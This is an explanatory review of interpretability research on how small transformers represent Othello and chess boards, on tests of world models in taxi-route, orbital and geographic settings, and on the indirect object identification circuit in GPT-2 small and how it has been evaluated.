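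This account is detailed but covers only a small part of the computation. In the first example, L1N421 supplies about 37% of the change in C4, and the move on A4 accounts for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the simple rule explains only 20–25% of one change on one square. The author conjectured that the model builds its board from a great many such rules, but left that to future work. The team found some indirect support across many games, where the probe's readings for individual squares rose and fell from layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding to the total and correcting each other.

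### Neurons that detect legal moves

The rules for the second step look more exact. The team counted 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The neuron that led Nanda to the relative coding seems to detect one of these patterns, in which C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the mover's own.

The team searched for more by treating each MLP neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of real cases it catches with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 at detecting some group of patterns. Those in layers 4 to 6 whose patterns all make the same move legal covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. With all neurons included and the F1 cutoff lowered to 0.9,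 coverage was 90.6%.

Ablating these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the neuron's move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is specific to the right move, but it is weak for a neuron that detects its patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons may detect the same patterns and make up for the loss. In layer 7, ablation instead raised the move's probability by 15% on average. The team suggested that the last layer evens out the predictions, since a model trained on random legal moves should give every legal move the same probability.

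Some other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. This is useful because a corner, for example, cannot be legal in the first few moves.

The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a description that researchers have since applied to arithmetic in language models. The label fits how the model computes the board better than how it chooses legal moves. Neuron L1N421 is a heuristic in the ordinary sense because it is usually right but sometimes wrong. A neuron that detects a legal pattern with an F1 above 0.99 is closer to implementing part of Othello's rules exactly.

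### Whether a tidier method is possible

The team said they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm working alongside the heuristics. But they thought heuristics would explain why the model makes mistakes, since a short conventional program for Othello would make none.

One reader replied that a transformer of this size may not have a much tidier method available. The obvious method, updating the board move by move, takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the model has only eight layers. Looking up boards it has already completed does not avoid this limit. Suppose each board is complete after layer 5. At move 20, an attention head in layer 5 can read the residual stream at moves 1 to 19, but only as it stood before layer 5, when those boards were incomplete. Heads in layer 6 can read the complete boards, but by then the board for move 20 is complete too. *The Topological Trouble With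 Transformers* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, arguing that if each state depends arbitrarily on the one before it, each must be in a higher layer than the last.

This means the model cannot have a component that works out the flips from the finished board of the previous move. It has to work from partial information, which can include rules that are probably right.

The rules may still have something in common. Another reader compared the model to a standard parallel circuit for adding numbers. Each part of the circuit does something simple and local, and no part looks like an addition algorithm, but a short recipe can generate the whole circuit. Othello-GPT's rules could likewise be a few templates repeated across the board. The team reported one piece of evidence against this idea, which is that the rule in L1N421 does not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the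 board.

Some of the model's partial information is more systematic than a rule about A4. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can read which discs the latest move flipped, with F1 rising from 0.75 at the start of the residual stream to 0.97 in the later layers. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the model's predictions largely shifted to match the board without that flip. The average number of errors, measured against that board, fell from 1.686 to 0.486. This information could be very useful at later moves, because a disc always belongs to the player who last placed or flipped it. A head that found the most recent flip of a square could determine the owner without reconstructing everything in between.

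*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), based on a bachelor's thesis, examines this part of the computation. Each of Maar's rules specifies a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc that ends the line, so the rules follow the logic of the game more closely than the rule for A4 does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* credits Maar with finding circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, which it counts as a mechanism that single-neuron rules do not capture. The bag of heuristics is therefore probably an incomplete account of how the model computes the board, even if L1N421 works as described.

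### An automated search for rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also extended the 2024 work from selected examples to whole layers. Two of its five authors, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, worked on the 2024 study, so it is not an independent check.

The researchers fitted a decision tree to every MLP neuron. Each tree predicted its neuron's activation from the answers to a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the true state of the board, the latest move and the discs that this move flipped. If such a short tree predicts a neuron well, the neuron follows a compact rule, which the researchers could read off the branches that lead to high activation.

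In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Neurons that follow rules were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the model computes legal moves. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the output of their trees, whole layers at a time, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Its performance dropped sharply when they used the neurons' average activations instead. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

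The researchers also tested whether the neurons for a pattern affect that pattern specifically. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They randomly picked one as the target and zero-ablated the neurons whose trees responded to it. They then compared positions where only the target pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other pattern did. General damage from the ablation should affect both sets of positions.

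| Effect on the legal move | Target, all 60 squares | Other pattern, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Other pattern, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The paper's abstract describes the effect as five to ten times stronger on the target pattern than on the other pattern. That is roughly right for large falls in the move's probability on the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block. But on average, the probability fell only about twice as far for the target pattern as for the other. Even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of the target positions. The researchers conclude that other mechanisms are at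 work.

These results support rule-like neurons in the second step. They also fit the two-step account well, because the rules are about the state of the board, and trees that used the probe's readings of the board did about as well as trees that used the true board. The search gives much less evidence that the first step also consists of rules computed by single neurons. Fewer neurons in the early layers fit a short tree, and the paper describes the computation there as more distributed. But the trees were limited to four questions, so some early neurons may follow longer rules that the search missed.

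### When a move breaks the rules

Cao and colleagues, none of whom worked on the original paper, studied how the model handles illegal moves. They divided these into three kinds: moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn.

The model rarely makes illegal moves. Cao and colleagues had it play 1,000 games against itself by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 885 of the games were legal throughout, which works out to about one illegal move in every 500. They also report a figure of 7.1% by move 58, which their appendix defines as the cumulative chance of an illegal move at any point in the game up to then. The caption to their graph misleadingly describes it as the probability that the model gives to illegal moves at move 58.

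To test whether the activations encode rule violations, the researchers took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5 at that move. A probe that classified moves as legal or illegal was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that also identified the kind of violation was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves onto occupied squares, which is odd because the model works out which squares are empty in its first layer.

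They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the residual stream vector moves from one turn to the next and compares that distance with the distance in legal games at the same stage. Illegal moves tend to shift the vector less. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the detector ranks the illegal move as more suspicious 68% of the time. This rises to about 75% when it uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features. The detector is better than chance but not very reliable, and at the threshold they chose, the basic version flagged 37% of legal moves.

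In a more direct test of the board representation, they collected 1,000 positions in which the move played flipped exactly one disc, and paired each move with another legal move that would not have flipped it. The probe's score for who owned the disc differed between the two moves by about 14 logits on average, a very large gap. By layer 5, then, the board representation usually reflects the flips that the rules require.

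Cao and colleagues conclude that Othello-GPT largely follows the rules of the game, but either a succinct algorithm or a large set of heuristics could produce that result. By layer 5, the model could already have corrected errors like those of L1N421, so readings taken there are weak evidence of its method. The researchers did not alter the activations that distinguish legal from illegal moves, so it remains unknown whether the model uses that distinction.

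## Whether a decodable state amounts to a world model

A linear probe can read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT, and editing that internal board changes the model's moves. Researchers often call this a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state behind a text, which the model uses to make its predictions. Some also require the model to behave consistently in unusual situations, or to rely on the same state when it learns a new task. A model could fail either requirement even if its board were perfectly readable.

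### Same state, same continuations

A common test of a sequence model is whether its top prediction is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, none of whom worked on the original Othello paper, use an invented game in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) to show that passing this test can be weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. A program that has no information about the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

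A researcher therefore has to look further ahead to find out whether a model has the state right. The paper treats each domain as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a fixed rule for which state each move leads to. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two states that really differ have some continuation that is legal from one but not the other, though it may be long.

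The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states, and checks whether the model allows different continuations where it should. Let $L_W(q)$ be the continuations that are legal from state $q$, and $L_m(s)$ those the model accepts after sequence $s$. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, set at 1%. Let $B_W$ be the shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B_m$ the shortest ones that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

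$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L_W(q_1) \setminus L_W(q_2))|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. If both sequences lead to the same state, there are no real differences, so the pair scores 1 if $B_m$ is empty and 0 otherwise. The sets are too large to list, so the team estimated the scores from samples.

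The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The team trained transformers on shortest paths, on shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy"), or on random walks. In all three cases the top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time. A linear probe found the current intersection with 91% accuracy for shortest paths, 92% for noisy shortest paths and 99% for random walks. The team also tested both versions of Othello-GPT.

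| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Still legal with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Taxi: noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello: synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

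For the last column, the team replaced each of the model's moves with a random legal move 10% of the time and counted the routes or games that stayed legal to the end.

The shortest-path model had a decodable state without a coherent model of the domain. It found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, and a probe could usually recover its current location. But when two routes led to the same place, the model rarely allowed the same continuations after both, and a few detours were enough to make it produce routes along streets that do not exist.

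Synthetic Othello-GPT, the model used in most of the work on board representations, passed every test. The paper's general conclusion that these models are much less coherent than they appear therefore doesn't apply to it.

The threshold probably exaggerates some of the failures. A model trained on efficient routes or strong play gives legal but pointless moves a low probability, and the test can count these as moves the model rules out. But the same models also failed with detours, and those results do not depend on the threshold.

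The 0.50 for random walks is harder to interpret. A pair of routes fails if the model treats even one of 30 sampled continuations differently, and the same model scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead. However, the street map they reconstructed from this model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate gave a much better map, so the model's errors seem to be more than occasional slips.

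### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Detours may also be too easy a test. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026), neither of whom worked on the Othello or taxi models, trained 24 chess models and played them against opponents designed to cause mistakes. The most effective opponent always chose the legal move after which the model gave some illegal reply the highest probability.

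Models trained on the three largest datasets predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. Yet this opponent forced an illegal move in 97–99% of games against the models trained on 10 million random games. Opponents succeeded less often when they chose the move to which the model gave the lowest probability, as in the harsher of the two detour tests (39–90% of games), or moved at random (67–87%). A more determined search might therefore find failures in Synthetic Othello-GPT despite its good detour scores.

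The researchers also trained linear probes to read the chess board from the model's activations. One opponent played to make the probe as wrong as possible, which sometimes led the model to make an illegal move. For models trained on the three largest datasets, only 2–19% of those illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In most cases, the activations contained enough information to rule out the move, but the model made it anyway.

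Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their models. This goes further than their evidence, because their probes read the last layer and, as with the one-layer Othello models, no later layer could have used the board. The models might have used it in an earlier layer and still got the move wrong. Editing the board in the middle layers would be a better test.

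### What a model treats as alike when it learns a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the taxi paper, describes the inductive bias probe, a test that involves further training. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many.

For Othello, the team gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, and every move sequence the label of the board it leads to. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences and had it label new ones. Since the labels are random, the model's answers depend on which new sequences it treats as similar to those it has seen. The team repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If $\phi(x)$ is the board after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the answer after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two scores are

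$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')],$$
$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr[\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')].$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same answer whenever the board is identical, and D-IB is high if it tends to give different answers for different boards. The team rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They compared a transformer pretrained on Othello moves with one that started the new task from random weights. They also fine-tuned both on three simple questions about the board.

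| Measure | Random start | Pretrained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| D-IB | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy: which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: which colour has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining made the transformer no more consistent about identical boards and more likely to treat different boards as the same. The pretrained model confused different boards more often when they had the same legal next moves than when their legal moves differed (D-IB of 0.458 versus 0.625, where lower means more confusion). The team found a similar gap in four other architectures. They suggest that these models group boards by what a player can do next, which is all that next-move prediction requires.

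There are good reasons not to conclude that the model lacks a board. The test used only sequences of at most ten moves, all of which came from reorderings of a single opening. A model that stores each square along its own direction will also have similar vectors for boards that differ by one disc. It would naturally give such boards the same answer after 100 examples, which lowers D-IB even if the model represents every square correctly.

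In the last three rows of the table, by contrast, pretraining helped with every question about the board. Vafa and colleagues argue that models with better inductive bias scores also do better on these questions, and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy, but without signs. The correlations calculated from the published figures, using the paper's ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB, are roughly the same size but negative. Higher scores went with lower accuracy, largely because of one untrained network with an extreme ratio. These results therefore do not show that the inductive bias probe predicts how well a model will transfer.

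### Planets without gravity

The same paper applies the method to physics. The team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only positions over time. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the next position ($R^2 > 0.9999$).

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the size of this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the team included two labelled points from every test system. That fixes the masses' contribution, and only the distance still varies. The model's predictions were poor all the same. When the team searched for a formula that fitted them, they got expressions such as

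$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)).$$

A nearest-neighbour predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities did well on the same task, and the formula search recovered Newton's law from its output. A learner that generalises from the right state can therefore do the task.

The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, which the paper takes as a sign that the model uses different laws for different data. But the samples were random draws from the same test set. If the model's predictions follow no simple law, a search can easily return a different formula for each sample, so the variation is weak evidence of how the model works.

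In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, a separate group at Stanford, looked for the cause. The original model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gives each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated random vectors, so the model has to learn from data that they are close together. In the released model, the best linear fit of position from these vectors has an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't work out $1/r^2$ from such a poor representation of position, although later layers could in principle improve on it.

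They then gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. With a long history of positions, these models fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, much as Kepler did. For a short time step $\Delta t$, however, Newton's law needs only the last two positions:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

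When the researchers restricted attention to the most recent positions, the transformers developed internal representations of the force. The researchers used simpler simulations, with one planet and the same central mass every time. Even so, the original failure now looks much more like a result of the tokens and the long context than a general limit of transformers.

### Seven models that learned Othello

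Yuan and Søgaard (2025), who had no part in the original Othello work, reach a more positive conclusion in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* than either paper by Vafa's group. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on all the synthetic games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, far above the roughly 0.2% expected if each move had an independent 0.1% chance of being illegal.

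To compare what the models had learned, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. On synthetic games, the mapped activations had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.97 with the other model's, where 1 means the same direction. In the examples they show, the square whose vector was closest to the predicted move's was also next to it on the board. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

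The comparison measures only whether two models agree, and they could agree because both track the list of moves or which squares are full. Yuan and Søgaard also used models trained on just 20,000 games for this comparison. On synthetic games, those models' top moves were illegal 27–38% of the time, so their similarity can't show that they share an accurate representation of the board.

The tests can give different results without contradicting each other because they measure different things. A model can make legal moves in ordinary games while representing only part of the board, as Othello-GPT's imperfect local rules suggest, but it must represent more of the board to handle long or unusual continuations. Fine-tuning depends on which features of the activations are easiest to reuse. The training data also matter, since the same architecture passed the compression test after training on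 random games and failed it after training on championship games.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

The debate extends to ordinary language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran Llama-2 on place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For places worldwide, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.88–0.91.

Much of this is possible from spelling alone, because a name's spelling often indicates its language and so its region. Garg computed a floor for these probes too, this time by counting short runs of characters in each name, and got 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes recover 63–77% of what remains above these floors, so at this scale the activations contain geographic information that the spelling does not.

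For New York City, the floor was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The published scores were 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest. Borough names and street numbers in the text could explain both scores, so the probes are not evidence of a street-level map.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a different baseline, static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. A probe using the average of the vectors for the words in a place name reached an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59. Llama-2 did better mainly by putting places in the right country. Within a country, every method ordered places poorly. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which separate places that share a name, matched the language model Pythia-2.8B. Barenholtz argues that a probe's success does not show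 whether a model has a map or only associations between words. Neither re-examination tested whether Llama-2 uses the coordinates.

### Which definition each result bears on

Yuan and Søgaard define a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, so that relations in the world carry over to the representation. The geographic probes test for such a mapping, and they support a coarse map of countries. The alignment between Othello models is only indirect evidence, because it compares models with each other. If the definition also requires the model to use the representation, the best evidence is still the editing of Othello-GPT's board representation. Neither the geographic re-examinations nor the chess study includes a comparable experiment.

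Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world model purely by behaviour, as accepting every legal sequence and no illegal one. Synthetic Othello-GPT comes close to this on their samples, while the taxi models and championship Othello-GPT do not. The chess study uses a weaker standard, soundness, which requires only that the model's chosen move is always legal. All 24 chess models fail it, but a single illegal move is enough to fail, so failing doesn't show how much of the board a model has wrong.

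The inductive bias probe tests whether a model generalises from the state when it learns something new. The orbital experiment also requires the model to have found the law behind the data. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish a model that tracks the state of the world from one that has a compact principle connecting the facts. A transformer that continues an ellipse can track a planet very accurately without representing gravity, just as Othello-GPT can keep an accurate board using many local rules.

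## The indirect object identification circuit as first published

The best-known circuit claim concerns GPT-2 small, which learned from ordinary web text instead of game records. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how this model does the IOI task, ending "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. All five authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names so far, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. According to the paper, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out this rule. (The abstract that the ICLR conference published for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads, but the paper's own list has 26.)

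GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object. The indirect object's probability averaged only 49%, since other words can also follow "to". The circuit is an account of how the model chooses between the two names and does not cover why it expects a name.

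### The prompts

The researchers generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in first names from a list of 100 and places and objects from short lists of common words. Each word is a single token, so the positions line up across prompts. Every template has a BABA version, which names the subject first, as in the example (John, Mary, John, Mary), and an ABBA version, which names the indirect object first (Mary, John, John, Mary). A model that always copied the second name would fail on the ABBA version.

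Another set, ABC, uses the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so there is no single right answer. The researchers used these prompts for mean ablation, averaging activations over ABC prompts from the same template. The average keeps information about the sentence's grammar but removes the original prompt's names and the fact that one of them occurs twice.

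The choice of prompts to average over turned out to be important. In an early version of the work, the team averaged over the IOI prompts themselves, and ablating the heads that detect the repeated name seemed to have very little effect because the average still contained the information that a name was repeated.

### How the circuit picks the name

The table lists the heads by layer and then by number within the layer, counting both from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

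| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
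| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write information about its position into the residual stream. The induction heads also convey this position, but indirectly, using the output of the previous token heads to find "and", the token after the first "John". An induction head would normally promote that token, but "and" is not the answer here, and the head's output instead indicates where "John" first appeared.

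At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the pointer from there into the residual stream at "to". This changes the queries of the name mover heads, so they attend to "Mary" more than to either "John". The name movers copy the name they attend to, which raises the logit for "Mary".

The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging protects the model from high loss when its prediction is wrong. The backup name movers contribute little on ordinary runs but take over some of the copying when an experimenter knocks out the regular name movers.

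### The evidence for each role

The team used path patching to find these heads, working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, swapped in one head's output from the matching ABC prompt, and held all the other heads at their original outputs. The change could then reach the logits only directly or through MLP layers. Swapping head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while swapping 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it.

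The researchers checked whether the three helpful heads copy names by taking the residual stream at a name, multiplying it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, and converting the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two negative heads, they flipped the sign of the output first, and the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

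The researchers applied the same method to the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads could be passing on which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. To separate the two, they patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with different names or a different name order and measured the logit difference.

| Name information | Original position | Inverted position |
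|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The two names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the position inverted, the model prefers "John" even when the name information is correct. The six results fit a simple sum quite well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is $+1$ for the original position and $-1$ for the inverted one, and $T$ is $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ for the original, random and swapped names. The model therefore relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on what the name is. The position seems to be relative, since patching from prompts with longer openings made no difference when the distance between the two occurrences of the subject stayed the same.

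The position information comes mostly from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads from prompts with an altered position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with less than 8% when the prompts repeated a different name in the same place.

The evidence for individual heads is uneven. On repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 clearly act as duplicate token heads, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 clearly act as ordinary induction heads. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have more diffuse attention patterns, and the team called them "fuzzy". The team also did not work out how an induction head's output encodes a position.

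To the researchers' surprise, knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. They looked for backup heads that had taken over and kept the eight with a direct effect above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four behave much like name movers. Two others copy both names about equally, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

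### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit with three formulas. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the mean logit difference over IOI prompts when mean ablation removes every head outside $C$, along with the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no assigned role. The MLP layers stay intact throughout. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first has little effect, but knocking out all of these together changes the logit difference to −1.1. The MLPs therefore matter to the task, but the circuit does not explain what they do.

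Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

The claim that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance comes from comparing their logit differences. The model's is 3.56, and the circuit's is 13% lower. The paper's minimality results are hard to reconcile with this figure, because one entry gives the intact circuit a logit difference of 2.62, or 74% of the model's. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Later researchers have also found that the score depends heavily on the kind of ablation used.

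A high score on this test is not hard to get. The researchers built a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and the fuzzy heads. It differed from the model by only 0.1, so judged on faithfulness alone, it is better than the published circuit, which has twice as many heads. This is partly because leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference, which can make up for other omissions.

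Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Suppose that a model has two separate mechanisms for a task, and either is enough. A circuit containing just one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removed that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail and the model would carry on. The criterion therefore requires

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

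to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, where $C \setminus K$ means $C$ without the heads in $K$. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, so the team tried a sample. Ten random subsets gave small scores, as did removing one whole class at a time. They then searched for bad subsets by adding heads to $K$ one by one, each time choosing the most damaging of ten random candidates. This produced scores of up to 3.09.

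A gap of 3.09 is 87% of the original logit difference (unrelated to the other 87% figure). With these heads removed, the circuit no longer behaves like the model. The subsets combine heads such as 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2 from several classes, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing. The naïve circuit was much less complete than the full one on random subsets and whole classes, but about equally incomplete under the search, so the full circuit's 13 extra heads improve completeness only on the easier tests. The search was quite limited, and worse subsets may exist.

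Minimality asks whether each head $v$ is needed. For every $v$ there should be some subset $K$ of the other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The freedom to choose $K$ is necessary because of the redundancy. Without all four S-inhibition heads, for example, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24, and putting back 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01. The scores range from 37% of the original logit difference for duplicate token head 0.1 down to about 1% for backup heads 9.0 and 11.9. The team counted 1% as enough, which is generous. For those two heads the change is from 0.41 to 0.45, in a circuit that has already lost most of its function. Later groups have found smaller circuits and rival ones.

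As a more practical test, the researchers used the circuit to design prompts that should cause errors. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it fail more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model ranked the subject above the correct name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an inserted sentence about the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the errors did not come simply from adding a sentence. This supports the claim that the model uses duplicate detection, but not the claims about which heads are involved. "Interpretability in the Wild" acknowledges that anyone could have found these prompts by trial and error.

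### A stricter check by one of the authors

Alexandre Variengien later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood Research had developed partly in response to this work. *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a statement about which activations a researcher can swap without affecting the behaviour. To test the hypothesis, the researcher applies resample ablation to all the supposedly unimportant connections at once and checks whether the behaviour changes.

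Variengien used the real prompt for the paths in the published circuit diagram and prompts with random names for all other paths. When every MLP along the circuit's paths was included, the logit difference was 1.854, or 50% of the original. It was 0.831, or 22%, under a narrower hypothesis that kept only the direct connections between the circuit's heads and allowed free paths only into certain inputs of those heads.

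These results probably fall so far below 87% for two reasons. First, random replacements do more damage than averages. Second, causal scrubbing tests connections, whereas the faithfulness test keeps or removes whole heads. In the faithfulness test, a name mover can read the induction heads' output at the second "John" directly, through a connection that isn't in the circuit and that causal scrubbing blocks.

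The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. But with 100 prompts, the average should still be accurate to within a few tenths, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as the faithfulness score had suggested, but did not think the results strongly undermined the paper's claims. This view is considerably weaker than what readers might infer from the 87% score. It holds that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, and that many more paths matter that nobody can describe briefly.

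### Why the circuit became an answer key

Finding the circuit took a lot of manual work, so researchers soon tried to automate the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Conmy, who also co-wrote the IOI paper, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works back through the model's connections. It replaces the signal along each connection with the one from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's output probabilities change by less than a set threshold.

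Conmy and colleagues used the published IOI circuit as the known answer for scoring ACDC. They labelled each connection in GPT-2 small as inside or outside the circuit, with 1,041 inside, and measured how many of these ACDC recovered and how many others it wrongly included. When ACDC was set to preserve the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers, because deleting them improves that measure. Conmy and colleagues warn that the human-made answer is "not 100% reliable" and probably both includes unnecessary connections and misses important ones, so an algorithm that correctly found a missing connection would get a lower score.

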